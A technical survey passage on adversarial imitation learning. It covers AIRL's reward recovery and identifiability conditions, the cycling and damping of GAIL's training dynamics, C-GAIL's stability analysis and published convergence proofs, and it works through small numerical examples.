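AIRL, the algorithm that Fu and colleagues propose, is the strongest reply to these problems from within adversarial imitation. It assumes a softly rational expert and gives the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The program inserts the learner's own probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and trains only the function $f$. The learner's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$. Maximising this reward is the same as maximising $f$ plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1.

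When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half, just as in GAIL. This requires $\exp f$ to equal the learner's probability, which is now the expert's, so $f = \log\pi_E$. In the 80/20 example, $f$ is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, a difference of 1.39, even though the discriminator's output is the same for both.

AIRL arrives at the same 1.39 for all three experts described above because it fixes the temperature at 1. A new learner that maximises $f$ without an entropy bonus always goes left. This is useful for the expert who slips, because the learner avoids the slips, but it would be a mistake if the expert wanted some variety. Maximising $f$ also fails if the slips outnumber the correct choices. For example, if a tired driver misses the same exit four times in five, $f$ gives missing it a higher value than taking it.

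With several states, $f$ can also be interpreted as an advantage. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total of reward and entropy bonus from state $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same total when the first action is $a$. The *advantage* of the action is $Q - V$. A softly rational expert at temperature 1 chooses each action with probability $\exp(Q-V)$, so $\log\pi_E$ is the advantage. The advantage is a valid reward in the training environment, but it only restates the expert's policy. For the courier, it favours turning left and would still do so after the roads were swapped.

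To separate the goal from the route, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of reward shaping, with $h$ as the potential. They can capture the information about where actions lead, so that $g$ can represent the reward. For the courier, $g$ can score the places themselves while $h$ accounts for the value of being on the way to them. A designer then discards $h$ and trains a new learner on $g$.

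In a deterministic environment with a true reward $r(s)$, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has the same structure. Under the conditions below, Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals $V$ plus a constant. They tested this in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward when $g$ depended only on the state, but returned a shaped advantage when $g$ could also depend on the action.

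Fu and colleagues also mix samples from the previous 20 rounds into the negatives, because a new learner has difficulty training from scratch on a reward fitted only to the latest policy.

### What AIRL's theorems require

Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state. If the two give the same optimal policy in the training environment, and that environment is *decomposable*, then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.

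An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if a third state can lead to either of them in one step, and if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is linked to C. In the proof, the two rewards can differ only by a shaping term. Since neither reward depends on the action, this term must be the same whichever action the expert takes, so all the states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. Because all states are linked, they all have the same potential, which adds only a constant to the reward.

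Gleave and Toyer give a simple environment that fails the condition. A robot on a checkerboard must move to an adjacent square at every step, so every move changes the colour of its square, and no white square is linked to a black one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 9 to the reward on every white square and subtracting 10 on every black square doesn't change which route is best, because the discounted −10 after each white square cancels the 9. If the robot later becomes able to stay still, it can stop on a white square and collect the extra 9 at every step, wherever the real target is. If it had been able to stay still during training, all the squares would have been linked, which would have ruled out this false reward.

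Theorem 5.2 states the converse, that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. The courier example is its proof. As written, the theorem is too strong because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. The shaped rewards of Ng and colleagues depend on the next state and still work under all dynamics. The theorem holds for rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

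Requiring the true reward to depend only on the state excludes many ordinary goals that depend on the action itself, such as saving fuel or avoiding hard braking. It also excludes the 80/20 example. With one state, $g$ and $h$ are each a single number, so $f$ is the same for left and right and cannot represent a preference between them. If left and right led to different lanes and the expert preferred being in the left lane, a state-only reward could explain the choice.

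Exact recovery also requires deterministic dynamics. Suppose one action leads with equal probability to states with potentials 0 and 2, while another always leads to a state with potential 1. Both actions give an average potential of 1, so equal averages no longer imply equal potentials, and the argument about links fails. Gleave and Toyer therefore restrict their version of Theorem 5.1 to deterministic environments. They add that AIRL has no general guarantee of reaching the global optimum that the recovery theorem assumes, and that they could not determine whether standard simulated robot tasks and Atari games are decomposable.

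### Later work on identifying rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains when an observer knows a softly rational expert's policy, temperature and environment. For any function $v$ that gives a number to each state, they prove that exactly one reward fits the policy and has $v$ as its value function:

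$$r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

An environment with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 rewards to determine. The policy fixes 4,000 of them and leaves 1,000 free, one for each state. Setting $\tau = 1$ and $v = 0$ gives AIRL's unrestricted $f$.

A second environment can remove this freedom. An observer who sees the courier turn left before the roads are swapped and right afterwards can tell that the reward is for reaching the destination. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two softly rational experts with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea. In practice, if the two environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated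 policies can cause large errors in the reward.

Cao and colleagues correct the conditions that Fu and colleagues gave for identifying the reward from a single environment. Decomposability is not enough. If the expert has only one available action and it can lead to any state, all the states are linked, as decomposability requires, but the expert never makes a choice and so reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues show that decomposability is the right condition for state-only rewards in deterministic environments, and in random ones where the actions in each state give at least as many independent sets of transition probabilities as there are possible next states.

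The ambiguity grows if the reward may depend on the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a softly rational policy then determines the reward only up to shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that keep the average the same. Suppose a driver who takes a certain road finds it dry 90% of the time and icy 10% of the time. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 0 for dry road and 10 for ice, so we cannot tell them apart from an expert's driving. If the chance of ice rises to 50%, the second reward averages 5, while the first still averages 1.

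Other choices of the two numbers could make the road worth any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the dynamics change, a reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can take any average value in the new environment. The result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state, and AIRL avoids it by requiring $g$ to depend only on the current one. AIRL can therefore recover the goal because it assumes the expert has a certain kind of goal, and further rounds of the loop cannot test that assumption if several rewards fit the same behaviour.

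Two papers from 2024 defend AIRL with a different condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) requires the rank of $P - I$ to be one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. The paper gives a three-state environment that is decomposable but fails this condition. From the middle state, the expert is equally likely to move to one end, move to the other or stay put, and it cannot leave either end after reaching it.

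This condition does not settle whether the reward is identifiable, because $P$ averages over the expert's actions, discarding the differences between them. If the three moves from the middle state belong to three separate actions, the environment is deterministic and decomposable, so a state-only reward is identifiable by Cao and colleagues' theorem. If every action instead produces the same random move, $P$ is the same, but the expert's choices carry no information about the reward. The checkerboard also passes the rank test when the robot can reach every square, yet it allows the false reward of 9 and −10.

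*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) calls the rank condition necessary and sufficient. It uses random matrix theory to show that large environments satisfy the condition with high probability, and concludes that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm rather than from AIRL's design. The calculation assumes random transition probabilities, so almost any state can lead to any other in one step, which is not true of roads or robot bodies. Satisfying the rank condition also would not guarantee the right reward.

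Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn that if the expert maximises reward alone but the learner trains with an entropy bonus, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the policy in the training environment. A wrong assumption about how the expert chooses actions can therefore distort the recovered reward even when the reward has the right form.

### When matching is enough

Someone who only wants the expert's results in the expert's environment does not need to identify the expert's goal, because policies with equal occupancy measures earn equal totals under every reward on state-action pairs. A hospital that wants a robot to deliver trays as well as its best porter does not need to know why the porter slows down at a particular corner. Skalse and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that the ambiguity in a softly rational expert's behaviour is harmless if the learned reward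 is used only to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

This is a strong argument for GAIL as a method of imitation, and it applies to many practical tasks. It allows for the learner copying the expert's mistakes, since the learner doesn't know the goal. It also assumes that the goal is a sum of rewards for individual state-action pairs. Suppose a gardener waters a plant on every fifth visit, starting at a random point in the cycle, and a learner waters it on each visit with a probability of 20%. If the state does not record the last watering, the two have the same occupancy measure, but the learner will sometimes leave the plant dry for a long time.

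A model that matches past behaviour can reliably predict future behaviour only if the environment stays the same. Cao and colleagues compare this limit to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model fitted to past decisions can fail when a policy changes. Predicting the new decisions requires knowing what people want.

In a game, each player's environment includes the other players, so it can change even when the rules stay the same. Bergerault and colleagues study this case with experts who play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They measure a learned set of strategies in two ways. The *value gap* is the most that any player loses compared with the experts when everyone follows the learned strategies. The *Nash gap* is the most that any player could gain by switching to another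 strategy while the others keep following the learned ones.

If the learner matches the experts' state-action occupancy exactly, the value gap is zero. The Nash gap is also zero if the experts visit every state. If they don't, another player can steer the learner into the unvisited states, as described earlier, and the Nash gap can then grow as fast as the largest possible gap. A learner that knew the rewards could at least try to work out a response in those states.

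Matching only how often each state occurs is weaker still. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state cooperative game in which the experts and learners both spend a third of their time in each state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the experts earn a total of 6.7 and the learners −10, because the same pattern of visits can come from different actions with different rewards. This happens even though every policy in the game visits every state.

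Imitation is safer if each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the other players do. For $n$ players, the Nash gap is then at most $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest average difference between a learner's action probabilities and the expert's in the states that the experts visit. With two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 4, compared with a maximum gap of 20 for rewards between −1 and 1. The bound holds even if the experts leave some states unvisited, because an opponent's deviation never changes an expert's best strategy.

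## Whether the alternating updates settle or cycle

The occupancy-matching theorem describes a saddle point but not the path to it. The learner and the discriminator each update in response to the other's latest update, so they can cycle instead of settling. Whether they do depends mainly on which negative examples the discriminator keeps and whether anything in the objective damps the updates.

### Full best responses

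Cycling is easiest to see when both sides respond fully in every round. In the 80/20 example, suppose the discriminator is always the best one for its current data, and the learner, with no entropy bonus, always takes the action with the higher reward.

Suppose each round's negative examples replace those from the previous round. A learner that always goes left supplies no negative examples of going right. The expert sometimes goes right, so D(right) rises to 1 and the reward for going right, $-\log(1-D)$, becomes infinite. The learner switches to always going right. Now the negative examples contain no left turns, so the learner switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Over many rounds it goes left half the time, so neither its latest policy nor its average policy resembles the expert's.

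Keeping all the old negatives changes the outcome. Let $q$ be the share of left turns in everything the learner has done so far. If the expert's data and the learner's data carry equal weight, the rewards are

$$r(\text{left}) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{0.8}{q}\Big), \qquad r(\text{right}) = \log\Big(1 + \frac{0.2}{1-q}\Big)$$

Left has the higher reward exactly when $q$ is below 0.8. The table shows a learner that starts with left and chooses left when the rewards are tied.

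| Round | Learner's action | Left so far | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 100% | 0.59 | infinite |
| 2 | Right | 50% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Left | 67% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Left | 75% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 5 | Left | 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | Left | 83% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 7 | Right | 71% | 0.75 | 0.53 |

From here on, the learner goes right once in every five rounds. Its overall share of left turns approaches 80% and is within one percentage point of that figure after 100 rounds. But its policy in any single round is still always-left or always-right.

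The alternating updates resemble *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach a saddle point in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Her theorem does not directly cover the alternating updates, because a discriminator has infinitely many possible outputs and the learner responds only to the latest discriminator.

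The alternating updates more closely match the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to minimise a convex function over a convex set. With the best discriminator, the learner's cost $\log(1-D)$ is the gradient of the Jensen–Shannon divergence at the learner's average occupancy measure. Finding the best policy for that cost and mixing its occupancy measure into the average is one Frank–Wolfe step. The same reasoning therefore applies to environments with many states, as long as the learner solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in each round.

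### Replay buffers

Many implementations keep a limited stock of past behaviour, called a replay buffer. AIRL, for example, uses samples from earlier rounds, and GAIL-DAC, a later version of GAIL with a "discriminator-actor-critic" design, also keeps a buffer. According to *C-GAIL*, GAIL-DAC's buffer was meant to remove a statistical correction called importance sampling, so preventing cycles was at most a side benefit.

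In the 80/20 example, even a short buffer moves the learner's average closer to 80% left. With full best responses, the learner goes left 50% of the time if the buffer holds one round, 67% with two rounds, 75% with three and 80% with four. The policy still flips from round to round.

A buffer also delays the discriminator's response to improvement. Suppose half the buffer comes from an early learner that went left 50% of the time, and half from the current learner, which already goes left 80% of the time, as the expert does. The buffer then contains 65% left turns, so the discriminator still gives left the higher reward and pushes the learner above 80%.

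### The last policy and the average policy

If only the average matches the expert, an engineer has to deploy the average, usually by storing the policy from every round and drawing one at random at the start of each run. Recent guarantees for adversarial imitation are often about this kind of average. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove their result for a uniform mixture of all the policies their algorithm produces. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also bounds the average shortfall over all rounds.

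A mixture can match the expert's occupancy measure and still behave unlike the expert on any given run. In the 80/20 example, the mixture goes left every time in 80% of runs and right every time in the other 20%, whereas the expert goes both ways within a single run. The difference could matter a great deal to a passenger on a run that always goes right.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, for a related problem where a program must maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold. A mixture of policies may meet the threshold on average even though some of them violate it badly, so the average is a poor guarantee for a safety limit. Storing every policy also takes a lot of memory.

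One of their experiments closely resembles the 80/20 example. The first of two actions earns a reward of 1, and a constraint requires choosing the second at least 70% of the time, so the best policy is 30/70. A standard algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weight on the constraint, much as dual ascent adjusts the weight on each action. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm's latest policy keeps oscillating around the optimum.

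The distinction also matters outside imitation. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train a simulator against policies that look for its errors. One of their theorems bounds the simulator's average error over the rounds, but not its error in the last round. They separately prove that their procedure for collecting new data converges to a saddle point.

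### Small gradient steps

GAIL's small steps aren't always enough to prevent the flipping, as a very simple game shows. One player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. In the 80/20 example, exact matching without an entropy bonus has this form up to a constant factor, where $x$ is the learner's share of left turns minus 0.8 and $y$ is the penalty for turning left minus the penalty for turning right. The saddle point is at $x = y = 0$.

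If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new values are $x - \eta y$ and $y + \eta x$. Squaring and adding them gives

$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The cross terms cancel, so every step takes the players further from the saddle point. Their distance from it doubles in about 140 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and in about 14,000 steps with $\eta = 0.01$.

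GAIL updates the discriminator and the learner in turn, and alternating steps behave differently. If $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant, so for step sizes below 2 the players circle the saddle point on a fixed ellipse. As with accumulated negatives, their average position approaches zero but their current position does not.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proved that GANs can behave in the same way. In their example, the Dirac-GAN, all the real data sit at the point 0. The generator produces one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope $\psi$. In an imitation version, the expert would always steer at exactly 0 degrees and the learner would always steer at $\theta$ degrees.

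While the learner is on one side of 0, the discriminator's slope grows and pushes it back. The slope is steepest when the learner reaches 0, so the learner overshoots and can't return until the slope reverses. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps move away from equilibrium at every learning rate. For alternating steps, they found stable cycles in simulation. Even with infinitely small steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so the updates cycle without getting closer to equilibrium.

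The example depends on the data lying at a single point. Earlier work proved that GAN training converges from starting points near the equilibrium if the real and generated data both spread over the whole space, and Mescheder and colleagues show that convergence can fail without this condition. They argue that images usually violate it, because realistic images form a thin subset of all possible arrangements of pixels. A deterministic expert with continuous controls also violates it, because the expert takes only one action in each state.

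The 80/20 expert is different because it uses both available actions. Suppose the learner adjusts its share of left turns and the discriminator adjusts the log-odds of its two scores, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, by gradient steps of the same small size. In a standard linear approximation near the saddle point, the learner spirals inwards when $\lambda$ is zero, with each turn about a third as wide as the last. Even simultaneous steps settle if their size is below about 0.5.

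This happens because the classification loss itself damps the discriminator. Once the learner matches the expert, any score other than 0.5 increases that loss, so training moves the score back toward 0.5. In the Dirac-GAN, the real data is at 0, where the discriminator's slope has no effect on its score, so a steep slope does not increase the loss once the generator also reaches 0. *Understanding and Stabilizing GANs' Training Dynamics using Control Theory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) moved the real data to 1, where the slope does affect the score, and the original GAN loss became stable. The paper still lists the same loss as unstable in full-sized GANs.

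### Regularisers that damp the cycle

If the loss provides too little damping, an engineer can add more. In the $xy$ game, suppose the second player's loss includes an added penalty of $\frac{k}{2}y^2$. For simultaneous steps and $k$ below 2, the long-run factor by which the squared distance from the saddle point changes per step goes from $1+\eta^2$ to $1 - \eta k + \eta^2$, so the players converge if $k$ is larger than $\eta$. The saddle point does not move, because the penalty's gradient is zero at $y = 0$.

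Mescheder and colleagues compared several GAN methods by whether they converge from a nearby starting point with a small enough learning rate.

| Method | What it does | Data spread over the whole space | Data on a thin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | No regulariser | Converges | Can fail |
| Wasserstein GAN | Limits the discriminator's slope | Can fail | Can fail |
| WGAN-GP | Pulls the size of the slope towards 1 | Can fail | Can fail |
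| DRAGAN | Pulls the size of the slope towards 1 near real data | Converges | Can fail |
| Instance noise | Adds noise to real and generated data | Converges | Converges |
| Zero-centred gradient penalty | Pulls the slope towards 0 | Converges | Converges |
| Consensus optimisation | Penalises large gradients for both players | Converges | Converges |

The discriminator must have a slope of 0 at the saddle point, which is why a penalty centred on 0 works and one centred on 1 can fail. The Wasserstein methods can fail to converge when the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator update. A Wasserstein GAN does converge if the discriminator is trained to completion before each generator update, but this is usually too slow.

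Xu and colleagues reach a similar remedy through control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system towards a desired state. They penalise the square of the discriminator's output, which is zero at the saddle point in their notation. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) continues this line of work. Its controlled version spirals into the Dirac-GAN's saddle point, while the baseline keeps cycling.

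Damping can also come from the learner's side. In the 30/70 experiment, Lu and colleagues add an entropy bonus for the policy and a penalty on the size of the price, each with a weight of 0.01. The latest policy then converges without averaging. But these terms can change the answer. Zhou and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to an objective with fixed regularisation, and that extending it to ordinary imitation would require accounting for the resulting bias.

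### Whether the expert's policy is a resting point for GAIL

*C-GAIL* argues that GAIL has a more basic problem than cycling. The paper models training as continuous motion, as if every update were infinitely small. Its two training equations are

$$\frac{dD(s,a)}{dt} = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{D(s,a)} - \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)}$$

$$\frac{d\pi(a \mid s)}{dt} = -\rho_\pi(s)\,A(s,a)$$

In the first equation, the expert's visits raise $D$ and the learner's visits lower it. In the second, $\rho_\pi(s)$ is how often the learner visits state $s$. Each step adds a penalty of $\log(1-D) + \lambda\log\pi$, and $A(s,a)$ is how much larger the expected total penalty is if the learner starts with action $a$ than if it follows its usual policy. Actions with a higher expected total than average become less likely.

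The desired state is a learner that matches the expert and a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere. An *equilibrium* is a point at which both equations equal zero, so training changes nothing further. Theorem 3.3 states that only the first equation equals zero at the desired state, so the desired state is not an equilibrium. *C-GAIL* concludes that GAIL cannot converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

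The conclusion requires $\lambda > 0$, a condition that the theorem omits. At the desired state, $\log(1-D)$ is the same for every action, so only the entropy term can change the learner's policy. In the 80/20 example, the penalty from this term is $0.28\lambda$ above the learner's average for left and $1.11\lambda$ below it for right, so the learner moves away from left. With $\lambda = 0$, nothing moves the learner, and a corollary in the paper's appendix confirms that the desired state is then an equilibrium.

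The published proof also mistakenly averages over the first action, which should be fixed in $A$. Taken literally, its formula would give a push of zero in the 80/20 example for every $\lambda$, because left and right lead back to the same state. Restoring the missing term gives the figures above, so the theorem holds for this expert whenever $\lambda$ is positive. It would not hold for an expert who already chooses uniformly between left and right, because the entropy bonus would not change that expert's policy.

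A positive $\lambda$ moves the equilibrium rather than removing it. In the 80/20 example, the new resting point satisfies

$$(1+\lambda)\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{0.8+q}{1.2-q}$$

where $q$ is the learner's share of left turns.

| Entropy weight $\lambda$ | Learner goes left at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 79.96% |
| 0.01 | 79.6% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.126 | 75% |
| 1 | 61% |

Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero on every task except the reaching arm, so the theorem's obstacle did not arise on the others. *C-GAIL* argues that the entropy bonus is essential for exploration and avoiding overfitting, and an engineer who needs a large bonus will get a noticeably more random learner. But a displaced resting point produces a constant error, so it doesn't explain why training curves oscillate.

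### Stability and the C-GAIL controller

An equilibrium does not guarantee convergence. The saddle point of the $xy$ game is an equilibrium, but players who start slightly away from it never reach it. *C-GAIL* therefore aims for *asymptotic stability*, meaning that a system that starts close enough to the equilibrium stays close and converges to it.

The full equations are hard to analyse because changing the policy in one state changes how often the learner visits all the others. The paper simplifies them by considering a single step, with a fixed probability $p$ of being in each state. Each state-action pair then has its own two equations:

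$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{p\,\pi_E}{D} - \frac{p\,\pi}{1-D}, \qquad \frac{d\pi}{dt} = -p\log(1-D) - p\lambda\log\pi - p\lambda$$

This simplification drops the rule that action probabilities must sum to one. With $\lambda = 0$ and $D = 0.5$, the second equation equals $p\log 2$ for every action. In the 80/20 example, the probabilities of left and right would both rise, which is impossible. Subtracting the average push across the actions keeps their sum at one and removes the problem. So without an entropy bonus, the desired state fails to be an equilibrium of the one-step equations only because they omit this constraint.

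The paper then adds a controller, a correction term in each equation:

$$u_D = -k\big(D - \tfrac12\big), \qquad u_\pi = p\big(\lambda\log\pi_E + \log\tfrac12 + \lambda\big) + \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_E} - 1\Big)$$

The first pulls the discriminator towards 0.5 with strength $k$. The second cancels everything that pushes the learner away from the expert's policy. Two of its terms, $\log\frac12$ and the separate $\lambda$, are the same for every action, so they would be unnecessary if the probabilities had to sum to one. The term with $\log\pi_E$ undoes the entropy bonus.

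To prove stability, *C-GAIL* approximates the controlled equations near the desired state by a two-by-two matrix. The system is stable if the matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here they are

$$\text{trace} = -8p\,\pi_E - k - \frac{p\lambda-\alpha}{\pi_E}, \qquad \text{determinant} = \frac{(8p\,\pi_E + k)(p\lambda - \alpha)}{\pi_E} + 4p^2$$

The published determinant has $-4p^2$ instead of $+4p^2$. Correcting the sign strengthens the result, because stability then requires only $\alpha < p\lambda$ and $k \ge 0$, a weaker condition than the paper assumes. The system is also stable when $k$, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are all zero, because the discriminator's classification loss supplies the term $-8p\,\pi_E$, which is enough for stability in this simplified system. This agrees with the inward spiral in the 80/20 example, where the probabilities do sum to one.

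The pull towards 0.5 is still useful, because the natural damping is weak for actions the expert rarely takes. For an action with $p = 1$ and $\pi_E = 0.01$, and with $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ at zero, each turn of the oscillation is only about 12% narrower than the last. With $k = 1$, each turn is about 83% narrower.

The practical algorithm uses only the discriminator's correction, because the learner's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The algorithm adds the penalty $\frac{k}{2}(D-\frac12)^2$ to the discriminator's loss. *C-GAIL* acknowledges that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

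The penalty leaves the equilibrium at the expert's policy when $\lambda$ is zero, but moves it further away when $\lambda$ is positive, because a discriminator held near 0.5 leaves less reward to offset the entropy bonus. In the 80/20 example with $\lambda = 0.126$, the learner's share of left turns falls from 75% to 74% with $k = 1$ and to about 67% with $k = 10$, both penalty strengths that the paper tested. Damping therefore explains the smaller oscillations that *C-GAIL* reports better than a restored equilibrium does.

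## What the convergence proofs assume and guarantee

Several papers prove that some version of the adversarial loop converges. Most bound the *imitation gap*, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. The loop can make this gap small without finding the expert's reward function.

### The first proofs

*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai et al., 2019) gave the first proof of global convergence, for linear-quadratic control. Here the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the penalty is quadratic in both, as when a drone hovering near a fixed point is penalized for the square of its distance from that point and the square of its effort. Alternating gradient steps on the policy and reward function converge to a unique saddle point, where both are optimal for the min-max problem. Near the saddle point, each step removes at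 least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen et al., 2020) allows much more general environments and rewards but proves convergence only to a stationary point. The gradient is zero there, so tiny changes to the policy don't help, though a very different policy might be much better. The paper measures progress by the smallest expected squared gradient over all rounds so far, which describes the best round rather than the last.

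*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a global convergence result for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their weights. According to Guan and colleagues, the proof also assumes that the environment has a linear structure, and it guarantees only that the loop reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on what the networks can represent.

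Guan and colleagues then removed the requirement of linear structure. Their objective is

$$F(\theta,\alpha) = V(\pi_E, r_\alpha) - V(\pi_\theta, r_\alpha) - \psi(\alpha)$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward, $\theta$ and $\alpha$ are the parameters of the policy and the reward, and $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward parameters. For each policy step, an inner loop trains the reward almost to its optimum. After $T$ policy steps, the largest value of $F$ that any reward can produce is within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its minimum. The error falls as $1/T$ for a regularised version of the capped policy step that GAIL uses. The algorithm records new expert behaviour at every reward update, so the proof does not cover overfitting to a fixed set of demonstrations.

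### Strong concavity and neural discriminators

The result of Guan and colleagues requires $F$ to be *strongly concave* in the reward parameters. For every fixed policy, the graph of $F$ must be a dome that curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction:

$$F(\theta,\alpha') \le F(\theta,\alpha) + \nabla_\alpha F(\theta,\alpha)\cdot(\alpha'-\alpha) - \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\alpha'-\alpha\|^2$$

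A dome like this has one peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly and which moves smoothly as the policy changes.

In the 80/20 example, suppose the reward has one weight per action and the penalty is $\frac{\mu}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights. The best weight for an action is then the expert's frequency minus the learner's, divided by $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$, a learner that goes left 50% of the time gets weights of +3 for left and −3 for right. At 70% the weights are +1 and −1, and at 80% they are zero. Without the penalty, the best weights would lie at the limits of the permitted range and flip when the learner crossed 80%. Guan and colleagues list linear rewards as a special case of their assumption, but a linear function has no curvature, so the curvature has to come from the penalty.

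A neural network usually breaks the condition because different weights can produce the same output. Consider a tiny network whose reward is $uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are weights and $x$ is +1 for left and −1 for right. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same reward, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives no reward at all. Against a learner that goes left half the time, the objective is

$$0.6\,uv - \tfrac{\mu}{2}(u^2+v^2)$$

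This objective is strongly concave only if $\mu$ exceeds 0.6, and then its peak is at $u = v = 0$, where the discriminator gives the learner no signal. With a smaller $\mu$, the discriminator still provides a signal, but the objective has two equally high peaks at opposite ends of the permitted range.

Larger networks have the same problem. Swapping two hidden units in a layer leaves the output unchanged, so if an objective with an ordinary weight penalty had only one peak, all the units in each layer would be identical at that peak. Guan and colleagues argue that a common regulariser easily satisfies their assumption. That is true of linear rewards, but a penalty strong enough to make a neural discriminator's objective concave would remove most of the network's flexibility. It would also weaken the guarantee, because the bound on the remaining reward gap is $\epsilon$ plus the largest value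 of $\psi$.

### Counting demonstrations and episodes

Later proofs give guarantees in terms of the number of expert trajectories, $N$, and the number of episodes, $K$, where an episode is one of the learner's own runs in the environment. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assumes linear transitions and rewards and proves that the average shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K} + 1/\sqrt{N}$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many episodes and four times as many expert trajectories.

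Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, extended the theory to general classes of functions with an algorithm called OPT-AIL. Let $\Delta_k(r)$ be the gap between the expert and the policy of round $k$ under reward $r$. The proof splits the gap under the true reward into two parts:

$$\Delta_k(r_{\text{true}}) = \big[\Delta_k(r_{\text{true}}) - \Delta_k(r_k)\big] + \Delta_k(r_k)$$

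The bracket is the reward error. OPT-AIL chooses each $r_k$ with a *no-regret* method, so over many rounds its rewards separate the expert from the learner almost as well, on average, as the best single reward in hindsight. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the average of the bracket cannot be much above zero, apart from sampling error. The last term is the policy error, which shrinks as the learner gets better at maximising each round's reward. The proof uses the true reward only as a point of comparison and does not require $r_k$ to resemble it.

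For tasks of $H$ steps, OPT-AIL needs about $H^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^4/\epsilon^2$ episodes to reach a gap of $\epsilon$, with both numbers multiplied by measures of how rich the function classes are. The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. It also assumes that the functions that predict future reward can represent the correct prediction for every reward in the class, and every update to those predictions. The proof does not require strong concavity, but it does require each optimisation to come close to the best possible solution, which gradient training of a neural network does not ensure.

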